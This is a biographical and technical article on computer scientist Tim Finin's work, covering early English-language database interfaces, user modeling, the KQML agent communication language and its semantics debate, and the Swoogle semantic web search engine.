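# Tim Finin: a career in knowledge representation, software agents and the semantic web

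## Education and early research on language, 1971 to 1991

Tim Finin (born 1949) is an American computer scientist who spent most of his career at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). He is best known for KQML, a language programs use to exchange knowledge, and Swoogle, a search engine for the semantic web, both of which he developed with colleagues. The semantic web is a project to publish data online with formal meanings that programs can use. Earlier, from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s, he worked mainly on programs that understand English and programs that keep track of what their users know.

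Those programs depend on knowledge representation, the branch of AI concerned with expressing facts and rules in a form a program can reason with. A knowledge base stores these facts and rules so that a program can query them. For example, a program could combine the fact that an engine is part of an aircraft with the rule that an aircraft with a failed engine cannot fly. An expert system applies a knowledge base about a narrow field, such as fault diagnosis, to give the advice a specialist would. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in a subject and the relations between them. Chandrasekaran, Josephson and Benjamins, in *What Are Ontologies, and Why Do We Need Them?*, describe ontologies as theories of content, in contrast to theories about the mechanisms of reasoning. A software agent is a program that acts autonomously and exchanges messages with other programs.

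Knowledge bases were expensive, and few people reused them. In *The DARPA Knowledge Sharing Effort*, Patil, Fikes and colleagues (1992) complained that each team usually built its own from scratch, even when several teams worked in the same area of medicine or electronics. Finin, a co-author, had already built several from scratch.

### From vision to questions in English

Finin started in computer vision. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from MIT in 1971, with a thesis called *Three Problems in Analyzing Scenes* under Patrick Winston, and then three years on the research staff of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. His longer *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists memos from those years, including one on finding the skeleton of a brick and one on tracking wires on printed circuit boards. In 1974 he moved to the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign,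 where he turned to language. David Waltz advised both his master's thesis (1977) and his doctorate (1980).

Waltz's group was building PLANES, a program that let people with no training question a database in ordinary English. The database held two years of US Navy maintenance and flight records for 48 aircraft, half of which had crashed or suffered major damage through mechanical failure (Waltz, Finin and colleagues, 1976, *The PLANES System*). PLANES parsed questions with an augmented transition network (ATN), a kind of grammar that the group took from William Woods's 1970 work. For his master's thesis, Finin wrote an interpreter and compiler for such networks.

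A transition network is a diagram of states joined by arrows. Each arrow has a label, such as "verb", and the parser may follow it only if the next word fits. In the PLANES report's small teaching example, the parser begins a sentence in START and moves to S2 after a noun phrase, S3 after a verb and S4 after another noun phrase. The noun phrase has its own network, which begins at NP. An article leaves the parser in NP, and a noun or pronoun takes it to S5, the end of the phrase. Whenever the parser enters this network, it puts the state to return to on a stack. Parsing "The dog bit the thief" takes ten steps.

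| Step | State | Next word | Stack | Move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | START | the | empty | store S2, jump to NP |
| 2 | NP | the | S2 | accept article, stay in NP |
| 3 | NP | dog | S2 | accept noun, go to S5 |
| 4 | S5 | bit | S2 | phrase complete, return to S2 |
| 5 | S2 | bit | empty | accept verb, go to S3 |
| 6 | S3 | the | empty | store S4, jump to NP |
| 7 | NP | the | S4 | accept article, stay in NP |
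| 8 | NP | thief | S4 | accept noun, go to S5 |
| 9 | S5 | none left | S4 | phrase complete, return to S4 |
| 10 | S4 | none left | empty | sentence recognized |

The parser needs the stack when sentences nest. An arrow at S5 leads back to START, so a noun phrase can contain a clause, which can contain another noun phrase, and so on. The report's example, "The man who owned the dog which bit the thief called the police", takes thirty steps to parse, with at most five return states on the stack. The network described so far only accepts or rejects sentences. An "augmented" network can also put conditions on arrows, and its parser can save pieces of the sentence in registers and assemble them into another structure, which in PLANES was a database query.

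Waltz and colleagues trace one request through PLANES. The user has just asked which A7 aircraft logged less than 5 flight hours in February 1973, and now types "Which ones logged betwen 10 and 20 flight hours in Jan?" PLANES doesn't find "betwen" in its dictionary, so it suggests "between" and waits for the user to confirm. It reduces "logged" to a root and a tense, expands "Jan", and compares the result with its stored patterns. Only planes can log flight hours in this database, so "ones" must refer to a type of plane. Registers left over from the previous question supply the type, A7, and the year. The program then writes a formal query, searches the 1973 flight files for A7s, and prints a list, or a graph if the answer suits one.

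This worked because the subject area was so small. The vocabulary ran to about 1,100 words, and the group could find only two ambiguous ones, "wing" and "flight". Even so, the group guessed in the report, without measuring, that in May 1976 PLANES could answer probably no more than 25% of a novice's questions. They thought a practical system needed to answer 90%. One problem was that almost every ordering of the phrases in a question needed its own stored pattern. In *Writing a Natural Language Data Base System*, Waltz and Goodman describe a more flexible design that finds the meaningful phrases, fits them into a template, and fills the gaps from the dialogue or by asking the user.

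Finin also spent part of 1977 as a visitor at IBM's research laboratory in San Jose, where he wrote a report on recasting the rules of Rendezvous, an IBM system for querying databases in English, as an ATN. In Illinois, JETS succeeded PLANES. In *JETS*, Finin, Goodman and Tennant (1979) describe the program as work in progress with two aims. The first was coverage, meaning that the program should know the concepts users bring up, and the second was closure, meaning that it should handle those concepts in any combination. Handling combinations was the hard part, and Finin wrote his dissertation on one common form of combination.

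### The thesis on compound nominals

In *The Semantic Interpretation of Compound Nominals*, Finin (1980) set out to build a program, as a component of JETS, that would recover the unstated relation between English nouns placed side by side. An "aircraft engine" is part of an aircraft, a "meeting room" is where a meeting happens, and in "salt water" the salt is dissolved in the water, but nothing in the words marks these differences.

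*The Semantic Interpretation of Nominal Compounds* (Finin, 1980), a conference paper that came out of the thesis, explains why this is harder than reading a clause. Word order and prepositions show who did what to whom in a clause, but a string of nouns lacks these cues. A reader understands "GM cars" only by knowing that GM is a company, that it makes cars, and that people care much more about who made a car than who made a pencil. Some compounds have several good readings. A "Chicago flight" may be going to, coming from or stopping in Chicago. Others are idioms, such as "hangar queen", which Navy crews called a plane with a terrible maintenance record. A reader can't work out that meaning from knowledge of hangars and queens.

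Finin's program stored its knowledge in frames. A frame is a record for one concept with named slots, called roles, and it inherits roles from more general concepts. The frame for repairing has roles for the agent, the object repaired, the instrument, the place and the time. The program applied three classes of rules to the frames. Idiomatic rules matched exact words, as for "hangar queen". Productive rules each built one relation. For example, the rule for "dissolved in" applied when the first noun named a chemical compound and the second a liquid, preferably water. Structural rules took the relation from the frames, and Finin considered them the most important because a few of them covered many phrases.

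The most common structural rule treats the first noun in a phrase such as "engine repair" as the filler of some role in the second, and the program had to decide which role. It collected the roles of repairing, discarded unsuitable ones, and scored the rest on how well an engine would fit. Each requirement the engine met added 1, and a failed requirement counted as minus infinity, which ruled the role out. Each preference added 4 if the engine satisfied it and subtracted 1 if not. The role's importance to the concept, on a five-point scale, contributed −1, 0, 2, 4 or 8.

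In an invented example of Finin's scoring, the object of a repair must be a physical thing, is preferably a machine, and has high importance, so an engine scores 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 in that role. The place of a repair must also be a physical thing but is preferably a building, and has low importance, so an engine scores 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The agent must be a person, which rules out an engine. The program would therefore interpret the engine as the object of the repair. When several roles remained possible, the result depended on how many there were, their scores, and the gaps between the scores, and the program could keep more than one interpretation.

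The rules could also call one another, and the paper's best demonstration of this is "pilot school". "Pilot" is one of a group of nouns that name a role in an activity, in this case the agent of flying, so the program set "pilot" aside and tried to attach flying to "school". The frame for "school" defined it as an organization that is the agent of teaching, so the program next tried to attach flying to teaching. The rule from "engine repair" applied to this pair, with flying as the thing taught. The program therefore interpreted "pilot school" as an organization that teaches people to fly, without needing a specific rule about pilots and schools.

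In compounds of three or more nouns, the program must first determine which nouns belong together. An "aluminum water pump" is a water pump made of aluminum, not a pump for aluminum water. The number of groupings grows exponentially with the number of nouns, so a separate parser compared the scores of neighboring pairs and built one strong reading without trying every grouping.

The paper supports this with worked examples but reports no accuracy on a collection of phrases, so it is hard to know how often the program interpreted compounds correctly. The program also relied heavily on the people who wrote its frames. It interprets "pilot school" well because somebody had already defined a school as the agent of teaching. Finin himself pointed out that any two nouns can form a meaningful compound in some context, with arbitrarily many relations between them, which no fixed set of rules can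 anticipate.

Finin next turned to context. In *The Interpretation of Nominal Compounds in Discourse* (1982), he acknowledged that the first program made no use of the surrounding conversation, though speakers often use a compound simply to refer to something they have already mentioned. He suspected that many such phrases need only a shallow analysis. Tribble and Fahlman, who later worked on the same problem, place the thesis among several systems that combine stored concepts with rules not tied to any one domain, and they share its emphasis on knowledge representation.

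### Modeling the user at Pennsylvania

Finin joined the University of Pennsylvania as an assistant professor in 1980 and stayed until 1987. His research there shifted from the meaning of sentences to the knowledge of the people who wrote them. With Jeff Shrager he built WIZARD, a help system that offered unprompted advice to users of the VMS operating system. With Ethel Schuster he worked on VP2, a tutoring program for people learning a second language. He also worked on expert systems, including FOREST, for automatic test equipment.

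Finin, Joshi and Webber (1986) argued in *Natural Language Interactions with Artificial Experts* that expert systems need richer conversation than databases do. Someone consulting an expert may not know the terms, may ask the wrong question, or may leave with a false belief, so the system should be able to define words, paraphrase, modify a question, and correct or head off misconceptions. In one example of heading off a misconception, from the Penn work, a user asks whether a certain computer is up. It is, but maintenance prevents anyone from logging on until 11 a.m. A plain "yes" would be true but misleading, and a program can detect this only if it has a rule that people who believe a machine is running also believe they can log on to it.

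Each of these programs needed a record of its user, which researchers call a user model. In *GUMS 1*, Finin and Drager (1986) moved that record from the individual program into a separate service, GUMS (General User Modeling System). An application would send GUMS the information it gathered about a user and query it as needed. The same software could serve a tutor, a help system or a database interface.

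GUMS began its model of a new user with a stereotype, an idea from *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979). The programmer stereotype, for example, held as certain that the user knew what a file was, and assumed by default that the user knew what a file directory was. If the application found that the user had never heard of directories, GUMS dropped the default and kept the stereotype. If the user did not know what a file was, the stereotype had to be wrong, and GUMS tried more general ones until it found one consistent with the facts.

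GUMS used four truth values to distinguish knowledge from assumptions: true, assumed true, assumed false and false. For example, one rule in Finin and Drager assumes that the user understands the term RAM, and another assumes that anyone who understands RAM also understands ROM. The system therefore answers "assumed true" when asked whether the user understands ROM. If the application then reports that the user does not understand RAM, the answer for RAM becomes "false" and the answer for ROM becomes "assumed false", because nothing now supports the conclusion that the user understands ROM.

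The GUMS prototype missed some consequences of new facts because it reasoned only backward, from a question to the rules that might answer it. Suppose, for example, that a user knows about input/output redirection exactly when she knows about both files and pipes. Even after the application established that she knew about redirection, GUMS still returned "assumed false" for files and pipes. Finin and Drager proposed rebuilding it around forward reasoning, which derives the consequences of each new fact, and truth maintenance, which revises conclusions when the facts behind them change. They were unsure that the gain would justify the extra computation. They reported a working Prolog program and plans to use it in several projects, but no trial with users. Robert Kass, whose 1988 dissertation Finin supervised, studied how a system could acquire user models automatically while giving advice.

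### Unisys in Paoli

In 1987 Finin left for industry but kept an adjunct post at Penn. He became technical director for knowledge-based information processing at the Unisys Center for Advanced Information Technology in Paoli, a suburb of Philadelphia. The laboratory had belonged to Burroughs, a computer maker that merged with Sperry in 1986 to form Unisys. The laboratory's staff did research in AI, computational linguistics and databases for the company and for government sponsors.

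In 1989 Finin, Rich Fritzson and Dave Matuszek published a way to add forward reasoning and truth maintenance to Prolog, both of which GUMS had lacked. He worked with Rebecca Passonneau, Carl Weir and Martha Palmer on connecting Pundit, a language-understanding system, to knowledge-based reasoning. He and Palmer also wrote up a workshop on how to evaluate language-processing systems, a question he had mostly left open with his own earlier programs.

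Work on providing knowledge as a service led to KQML. Finin lists a 1989 paper with Fritzson, *How to Serve Knowledge*, on the design of a knowledge base server, a program that holds a knowledge base and makes it available to other programs. The server would extend to knowledge in general what GUMS had done for facts about users. *Enabling Technology For Knowledge Sharing* cites the paper for one of its modes of reuse, in which one module calls another while both are running and no code is copied. Don McKay, Robin McEntire and Anthony O'Hare joined Finin and Fritzson on a related project, the Intelligent System Server. In 1990, McKay, Finin and O'Hare described an "intelligent database interface".

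Finin moved to UMBC in 1991 to chair its computer science department, and Fritzson also came to work there. McKay and McEntire stayed with Unisys. The four later wrote *KQML as an Agent Communication Language*.

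## KQML, a language for communication between programs, 1990 to 2002

A knowledge base server is useful only if other programs can query it. Around 1990, programmers usually built a separate connection for each pair of programs that had to exchange knowledge. That year, Finin and his Unisys colleagues began experimenting with a common language, which became KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. They developed it within the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a consortium of AI researchers from universities and companies.

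### The Knowledge Sharing Effort

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, was the consortium's main backer. The funding was relatively modest, according to Labrou and Finin's *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*. Dozens of researchers took part over about five years, including Tom Gruber, who wrote the 1991 article *Enabling Technology For Knowledge Sharing* with Finin and five others. Gruber calls the article the effort's "manifesto". It identifies four obstacles to sharing knowledge and assigns a working group to each.

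| Obstacle | Working group | Approach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge bases use different representation languages | Interlingua | An intermediate language, KIF, with translators into and out of it |
| Languages of the same family differ in arbitrary ways | Knowledge Representation System Specification | A common specification for each family |
| Programs have no agreed way to query one another | External Interfaces | KQML |
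| Knowledge bases divide up the same subject differently | Shared, Reusable Knowledge Bases | Shared ontologies |

The last obstacle is that two programs can use the same language but sort objects into different categories. One knowledge base might divide objects into physical and abstract, and another into those that can be taken apart and those that can't. Neither program can then use the other's facts until somebody works out how the two sets of categories relate.

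Finin co-chaired the External Interfaces group. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as chair of computer science at UMBC until 1995 and director of the university's Institute for Global Electronic Commerce from 1999 to 2002.

The first large application KQML's designers had in mind was military transport. Finin, McKay and Fritzson (1992), in *An Overview of KQML*, describe a demonstration in which one program wrote a complete deployment plan and another simulated it to check whether the available transport could carry it out. They eventually wanted about a hundred programs to exchange partial results, so that if a scheduler found a conflict, the planner could switch to another option at once instead of finishing a plan that would fail. Programs would also join and leave while the system was running.

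Programs usually communicated through remote procedure calls, in which one program runs a named function on another machine. In *KQML* (1994), Finin, Fritzson and colleagues objected that the competing standards for such calls were incompatible and all too low-level. A program that needed a piece of information had to know which function to run to get it.

### Inside a message

A KQML message consists of some content and a performative, a word for what the sender is doing with the content, such as asking, telling or subscribing. The philosopher J. L. Austin coined the term for verbs that people use to perform an action by speaking, as in "I promise". The content can be in any language the two agents share. KQML software reads only enough of it to find where it begins and ends.

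In their main 1994 paper, Finin and colleagues give this query about the price of a share of IBM:

```
(ask-one
  :content (PRICE IBM ?price)
  :receiver stock-server
  :language LPROLOG
  :ontology NYSE-TICKS)
```

The performative, `ask-one`, marks the message as a question and requests a single answer. The `:content` field holds the question, with `?price` as the blank to fill in. The `:receiver` field names the agent that should answer. The `:language` field identifies the language of the question, a version of Prolog, so that the receiver can parse it. The `:ontology` field names the vocabulary that defines `PRICE` and `IBM`. A program that delivers messages can use the last two fields to find a suitable agent without interpreting the question.

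Labrou and Finin later published the same query with two more fields, the sender's name and a label for the reply (`ibm-stock`). The stock server answers with a `tell` message that contains `(PRICE IBM 114)` and repeats the label, so the sender can match the answer to its query even if other messages arrive in between.

The performative determines how the server delivers its answers. With `ask-all`, the server puts every answer into one message. The query in the paper's example, for IBM prices and their times, could produce a long list. With `stream-all`, the server sends each answer in a separate message. If the sender wraps this request in `standby`, the server holds the answers and releases one each time the sender transmits `next`. The sender can also request all the remaining answers at once or tell the server to discard them.

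If the sender wraps the request in `subscribe`, the server sends a new message whenever the price of IBM changes, and the sender can do other work in the meantime. Most internet services in 1994 only responded to requests, but Finin and colleagues wanted agents that could bring new information to a user's attention.

KQML reserved about two dozen performatives. An agent could support as few as one or two of them, and a group of agents could add their own. Anyone who used a reserved performative had to follow its standard meaning, which at that point was described only in English.

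### How agents find each other

The stock server can use another performative, `advertise`, to announce that it accepts subscriptions to share prices. It would normally send this to a facilitator, an agent that helps other agents find each other and routes messages between them. Finin and colleagues give an example with three agents. A wants to know whether a statement X is true, B may know, and F is a facilitator. If A already knows about B, it can ask B directly. Otherwise it can ask F for help in four ways.

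| Performative A sends to F | What F does | Who gives A the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `subscribe` | Watches for X and informs A if B reports that X is true | F |
| `broker` | Puts the question to B and passes the reply back | F |
| `recruit` | Passes A's question to B | B |
| `recommend` | Gives A the name of B, and A then asks B | B |

In the last three cases, F relies on B's advertisement to determine that B accepts this kind of question. For a single question, it makes little difference whether A asks F to broker or to recruit. For a subscription, however, a broker has to relay every update, while a recruited agent sends its updates straight to A. A recommendation makes more sense when A is likely to have further questions for B.

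Finin's group wrote one version of the KQML software in Common Lisp and another in C. Each agent had a router, a separate process that sent and received its messages, so programmers could connect an old expert system to the network without rewriting much of it. The router registered the agent with the local facilitator when the agent started and unregistered it when it stopped.

An early interface for Prolog intercepted any search for a fact that another agent supplied, sent a KQML query, and returned the answer as if it had come from the program's own database. The programmer only had to declare which kinds of facts were remote.

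### The prototypes

Two of the experiments in the 1994 paper were part of a military planning program run by ARPA (as DARPA was then called) and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory. In the first, KQML linked a planner, a scheduler, a knowledge base and a tool that reasoned from past cases. All four already existed, and nobody had designed them to work together.

The second experiment ran over the internet between three sites and used a chain of programs to answer questions using data from several databases. If a query found no answers, the first program, CoBASE, loosened it and tried again. SIMS selected which sources to consult and divided the query among them. A LIM server in front of each database turned rows of data into objects that a knowledge-based system could use. Other groups used KQML to connect engineering design tools, and a Stanford team built a facilitator that, unlike a router,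 reasoned about the content of messages.

These experiments are good evidence that KQML could join existing programs written in different languages, but weak evidence that it did so better than the alternatives. Finin and colleagues call it highly effective for integrating design tools and say it lowered the cost, but they give no costs, speeds or failure rates. They also report no trial in which teams built agents from the written specification alone and then tried to connect them. Such a trial would have been the real test of a common language, and KQML ran into trouble on this point.

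### The dispute over meaning

The designers knew that English descriptions of the performatives weren't enough. Finin and colleagues wrote in 1994 that KQML had no formal semantics yet, and UMBC's *Semantics*, a page in the project's online documentation, calls the matter "still an open issue". The designers did have a rough model in which every agent has a store of beliefs and a store of goals. An agent that sends `tell` asserts that a sentence is in its own belief store, and an agent that sends `achieve` asks the receiver to add something to its goals.

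Smith and Cohen explain in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* (1996) that without a precise semantics, one designer can't be sure that another has understood a performative in the same way, and anyone who adds a performative has nothing to guide them. Two programmers could read the same English description of `tell` and disagree about whether an agent may send one that nobody asked for, or whether the receiver has to believe it. Their agents could then exchange well-formed messages and misunderstand them.

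Smith and Cohen also repeat Cohen and Levesque's 1995 argument that KQML's long list of performatives came down to essentially two kinds of act, requests and assertions, with many kinds of content. On this view, `ask-if` is a request to be told something. The argument fits most of the list, but `advertise` is an awkward case because an agent that sends it also commits itself to handling certain messages later.

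Yannis Labrou, who wrote his 1996 UMBC dissertation on the subject, worked out a reply with Finin. They published a first version in 1994 and a fuller one in 1997. *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* gives each performative three sets of conditions. Preconditions must hold before the sender sends the message or the receiver can process it. Postconditions hold once the receiver has processed it. Completion conditions describe the situation when the exchange has served its purpose. The conditions refer to what agents believe, know, want and intend, but Labrou and Finin intend these words only as a way of viewing a program. For instance, an agent "believes" a statement if the statement is true for the agent or the agent can prove it.

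Their sample message comes from biblical genealogy. Agent A sends B an `ask-if` message about the statement `spouse(adam,eve)`.

1. Before sending it, A must want to know whether B believes the statement. A must also know that B intends to process such questions, normally because B has advertised this.
2. Once B has processed the message, B knows that A wants to know.
3. B can now reply with `tell`, which has two preconditions for its sender. B must believe the statement, and B must know that A wants the information.
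4. After the reply, A knows that B believes the statement. Labrou and Finin write this as Know(A, Bel(B, X)), and it completes the exchange.

This answers both questions about `tell`. An agent may send one only when asked, and the receiver learns what the sender believes without having to believe it too. In their later survey, Labrou and Finin suggest a separate performative, `proactive-tell`, for agents that volunteer information. If B has no answer, it sends `sorry`, and the usual postconditions don't hold.

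The same method clarifies what a broker does. When a broker passes on an answer, it wraps the original `tell` in a `forward` message that leaves out the name of the agent that answered. Agent A therefore learns that some agent believes X, but can't conclude that the broker believes it.

Labrou and Finin then wrote a grammar of permitted conversations, whose words are messages. A `tell` can't open a conversation, because someone must first have asked a question. Nor can a conversation end with an `ask-if`, because the program that asked doesn't yet have its answer. The grammar also requires the reply to concern the same statement as the question and to carry the right label. In 1997 they proposed a revised specification of the whole language in *A Proposal for a new KQML Specification*.

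Smith and Cohen defined messages by the teams they create. A request followed by a confirmation commits both agents to the task. An agent that discovers the task is finished or impossible may give it up, but must make sure the other agent knows. Their account describes cooperation in more depth than Labrou and Finin's conditions do, but it assumes that agents are sincere.

Under both approaches, it is hard in practice to tell whether a given agent obeys the rules, because a program's messages don't reveal what it believes, and many programs keep no record of beliefs at all. Labrou and Finin conceded much of this around 2000, writing that the logics behind such semantics often can't be computed, or not efficiently, and that programmers whose agents had no model of belief would probably follow their intuitions.

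They also thought the debate had distracted from more ordinary problems. Each group had its own software for parsing messages and its own conventions for naming and registering agents. An agent's name, such as "labrou", did not indicate its network address. Labrou and Finin thought small differences like these were much of the reason that systems supposedly using the same language failed to work together. They recommended that agents agree on scripted conversations, which depend on observable behavior. They also recommended that programmers encode messages in XML, a text format for which the web already had good tools.

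### The FIPA language

By then KQML had a rival, the Agent Communication Language (FIPA ACL) of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. The early members of FIPA, a standards body founded in 1996, included Siemens, France Telecom and NEC. FIPA ACL kept KQML's message layout and its separation of the performative from the content. Labrou and Finin call the two languages almost identical in their basic concepts. FIPA published a formal semantics as part of its specification, along with standard protocols for auctions and other interactions.

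The two languages differ in their semantics. The nearest FIPA equivalent of KQML's `tell` is `inform`. The sender of an `inform` must believe the statement and must not think that the receiver already has a view on it. The sender also intends the receiver to believe the statement, though FIPA doesn't guarantee that it will. With `tell`, the receiver must want the information, and it need only learn what the sender believes. Labrou and Finin concluded that exact translation between the two languages was impossible, but that this might matter little to programmers whose agents didn't represent beliefs.

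FIPA also dropped KQML's special performatives for registering agents and finding help. A FIPA agent requests these services as it would any other action. Labrou and Finin found this purer, but noted that FIPA had described the actions only in ordinary language, which critics had also complained about in KQML.

### KQML and the protocols of language-model agents

Agents built on large language models have revived interest in common protocols. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) compare the old languages with two new protocols in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, a survey since updated to cover 2026. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to outside tools and data. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents find and communicate with each other. By the survey's count, work on agent communication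 languages peaked in 2003 at about 44 of every 100,000 computer science publications, while "agentic AI" reached about 807 in the first five months of 2026.

A2A resembles KQML more closely than MCP does. *LDP* (2026), a proposal for another agent protocol, explains that each A2A agent publishes an Agent Card with its name, description, version, address and skills. The card does roughly the same job as KQML's `advertise`, although a KQML advertisement specifies the form of the messages that an agent will accept. MCP uses a form of remote procedure call, the technique that Finin and colleagues had considered too low-level.

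Such a protocol can now be enough partly because a language model can interpret a request or a description in ordinary English. KQML agents needed a shared ontology to interpret these. Petrova and colleagues say that meaning has moved from the platform and the data into the model. They argue that MCP and A2A respond directly to the failings of earlier systems, such as brittle ontologies and the complexity of FIPA's standards. That is plausible, but similar features don't prove that the designers of MCP or A2A worked from KQML.

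Other recent papers treat KQML only as a predecessor. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) gives KQML and FIPA ACL as the well-known examples from before language models. *The Cost of a Hop* (2026) and *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) cite the 1994 KQML paper. *Coral Protocol* (2025) states that the older languages "have not been the foundation" of the new agents, whose developers often prefer lightweight data formats or plain language.

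A committee drawn from several projects created KQML, with Finin, McKay and Fritzson as major contributors to its early design. Its messages were Lisp-style lists like the IBM query, and Labrou and Finin later proposed XML as a remedy. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) gets both points wrong, crediting KQML to Genesereth and Ketchpel and partly blaming "heavyweight XML-style encodings" for its limited use.

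KQML's direct influence is easier to document in older kinds of agent software. FIPA ACL kept KQML's syntax and its separation of performative from content. Jason, a platform for programming autonomous agents, uses KQML as its communication language, according to its documentation, and implements performatives such as `tell`.

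## The semantic web and the Swoogle search engine, 2000 to 2012

A KQML message named the ontology that defined its terms, but the two agents already had to share that ontology. The semantic web was meant to put ontologies and data online, where any program could fetch them. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C, 2000), the web's main standards body, described the aim in a research proposal as doing for data what HTML, the language of web pages, had done for text. Web pages suit human readers, but a search engine of that period couldn't tell whether a page about Ravens concerned birds or a football team.

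### Triples and ontologies

RDF, the basic language of the semantic web, expresses each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Search on the Semantic Web* (Ding, Finin and colleagues, 2005) includes a ten-line file about Li Ding, one of Finin's doctoral students. The file contains four triples, shown here in plain words.

| Subject | Relation | Object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| this individual | is a | Person |
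| this individual | has the name | "Li Ding" |
| this individual | has the mailbox | Ding's email address |
| this individual | is the same as | the individual in Ding's own profile |

"Person", "name" and "mailbox" come from FOAF (Friend of a Friend), an ontology for describing people. Each term's full name is a web address, so a program can tell one publisher's "Person" from another's and can often look up the definition at that address.

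OWL, the language for writing ontologies, lets a program derive facts that nobody has published. The FOAF ontology uses OWL to declare that no two people share a mailbox. Suppose one file gives Li Ding's mailbox, and a file on another website states that someone with that mailbox works at UMBC. A program that reads both files can conclude that Ding works at UMBC, even if the two publishers have never heard of each other.

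### Finin's work on the standards

DARPA began funding a language of this kind in 1999 through the DARPA Agent Markup Language (DAML) program. Finin lists a $2 million DAML grant for 2001 to 2006. He led the project with Jim Mayfield of Johns Hopkins and Benjamin Grosof of MIT, according to its final report, *DARPA Agent Markup Language (DAML) Tools for Supporting Intelligent Annotation*. The team studied how software agents could use semantic web data and how to build search systems for it.

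American and European researchers combined DAML with OIL, a language developed in Europe, and W3C used the result, DAML+OIL, as the starting point for OWL. Finin was a member of the W3C working group that wrote the OWL specification from 2001 to 2005. He was later an editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Web Semantics*, from 2006 to 2016 according to Finin (2025).

At UMBC, he did most of this work in ebiquity, a research group whose faculty also included Anupam Joshi and Yun Peng. Students built much of the group's software. UMBC ebiquity's *Swoogle* names Pavan Reddivari as architect of the search engine's first version and Li Ding as architect of versions 2.0 and 3.1.

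### Finding the documents

*Swoogle* (Ding, Finin and colleagues, 2004) starts from a problem that the Knowledge Sharing Effort had also faced. People who can't find a suitable ontology write a new one, which is often too specialized for anyone else to reuse. Most existing directories of ontologies relied on people to submit addresses, and Google was little help. When the group searched it for "person ontology", the first ten results didn't include FOAF, the most widely used ontology for describing people.

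Swoogle first had to find semantic web documents, online documents written in RDF, OWL or a related language. Google had indexed about 4.3 billion pages by May 2004, far too many for Swoogle to check one by one, so Ding and colleagues used Google to find likely candidates. They searched for file names with endings such as ".rdf" and ".owl".

Google returned at most 1,000 results for any query, but a single search for RDF files had about 246,000 matches. Swoogle's crawler got around the limit by adding different keywords to the same search and combining the results, which produced as many as 20,000 candidate addresses at a time. By 2005, once Swoogle had found a semantic web document on a website, it also searched Google for more on that site alone, which could return up to 1,000 results for each site.

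Two more crawlers worked without Google. One explored the website around a known document and skipped files that were unlikely to be useful, such as images. The other read the semantic web documents and followed their links. The address of a term often leads to the ontology that defines it, an ontology may import another by name, and a FOAF profile often points to other people's profiles. By July 2005 Swoogle had 58,862 documents ending in ".owl". The Google search for that ending had contributed only 1,777 of them, partly because the other crawlers had often found the same files already.

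The 2004 paper reports how many candidates turned out to be semantic web documents, as of August 30 that year.

| File ending | Share that qualified | Semantic web documents | Candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .rss | 92% | 7,712 | 8,359 |
| .owl | 67% | 3,138 | 4,669 |
| .daml | 61% | 2,256 | 3,699 |
| .rdf | 60% | 111,350 | 184,992 |
| .n3 | 35% | 1,523 | 4,326 |
| none | 5% | 7,258 | 154,591 |

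Any one file without an extension was unlikely to be a semantic web document, but there were so many of these files that they yielded more than twice as many semantic web documents as the ".owl" files did.

### Telling ontologies from data

Swoogle's database held metadata about each document and left out most of the triples. The metadata covered the document's format and language, the terms it defined, and the other documents it imported, extended or took terms from. Ding and colleagues conceded that this choice was "less obviously a good one" than crawling, but they wanted a system that could grow to tens of millions of documents. As a result, Swoogle could direct a program to the files about Li Ding but couldn't itself combine them to work out where Ding was employed.

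Swoogle counted the classes, properties and individuals that each document defined, to separate the ontologies needed for publishing data from documents full of data, where people could look for facts. A class is a kind of thing, such as Person. A property is a relation, such as having a mailbox, and an individual is a particular thing, such as Li Ding.

```
ontology ratio = (classes + properties) / (classes + properties + individuals)
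```

The FOAF ontology defined 12 classes, 51 properties and no individuals, so it scored 63/63, or 1. Finin's own FOAF profile defined three individuals and no new terms, so it scored 0. A document that defines the class Color and then lists blue, green and red as individual colors scores 1/4.

Swoogle counted a document as an ontology if it scored above 0.8. Any such cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, because many ontologies include a few individuals. *Finding and Ranking Knowledge on the Semantic Web* (Ding, Pan and colleagues, 2005) reports a score of only 0.84 for the FOAF ontology.

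### Ranking the results

Google's PageRank algorithm estimates how often a reader who clicks at random would arrive at each page. The reader follows a link from the current page with probability d, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page. Every link on a page is equally likely to be followed.

Swoogle's designers thought equal odds made little sense for semantic web documents, whose links have different meanings. If a document imports an ontology, a program has to read that ontology to understand the document. It has less reason to follow a link to an ontology that supplies only one term. Swoogle therefore gave each type of link a weight:

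```
rank(a) = (1 − d) + d × Σ rank(x) × w(x,a) / w(x)
```

The sum runs over every document x that links to a, where w(x,a) is the total weight of the links from x to a, and w(x) is the total weight of all links out of x. A document that uses many terms from a therefore contributes more to a's rank than a document that uses only one. PageRank has the same form, but it divides the rank of x equally among x's links.

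Ding and colleagues don't publish their weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Document x has rank 1 and is the only document that links to a and b. It imports a, with weight 4, and uses one term from b, with weight 1. With d = 0.85, the ranks are:

- a: 0.15 + 0.85 × 4/5 = 0.83
- b: 0.15 + 0.85 × 1/5 = 0.32

With equal weights, both would score 0.15 + 0.85 × 1/2 = 0.575. A document with no incoming links scores 0.15, and about half of the first 11,000 documents in Swoogle had that score. Ding and colleagues concluded that the documents they had crawled were poorly connected.

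Swoogle then gave ontologies a bonus. *Swoogle* (Finin, Ding and colleagues, 2005) describes a version in which an ontology's final score is its own rank plus the ranks of all the documents that import it, directly or through other ontologies. These ranks are added because a program that reads any of those documents must also read the ontology.

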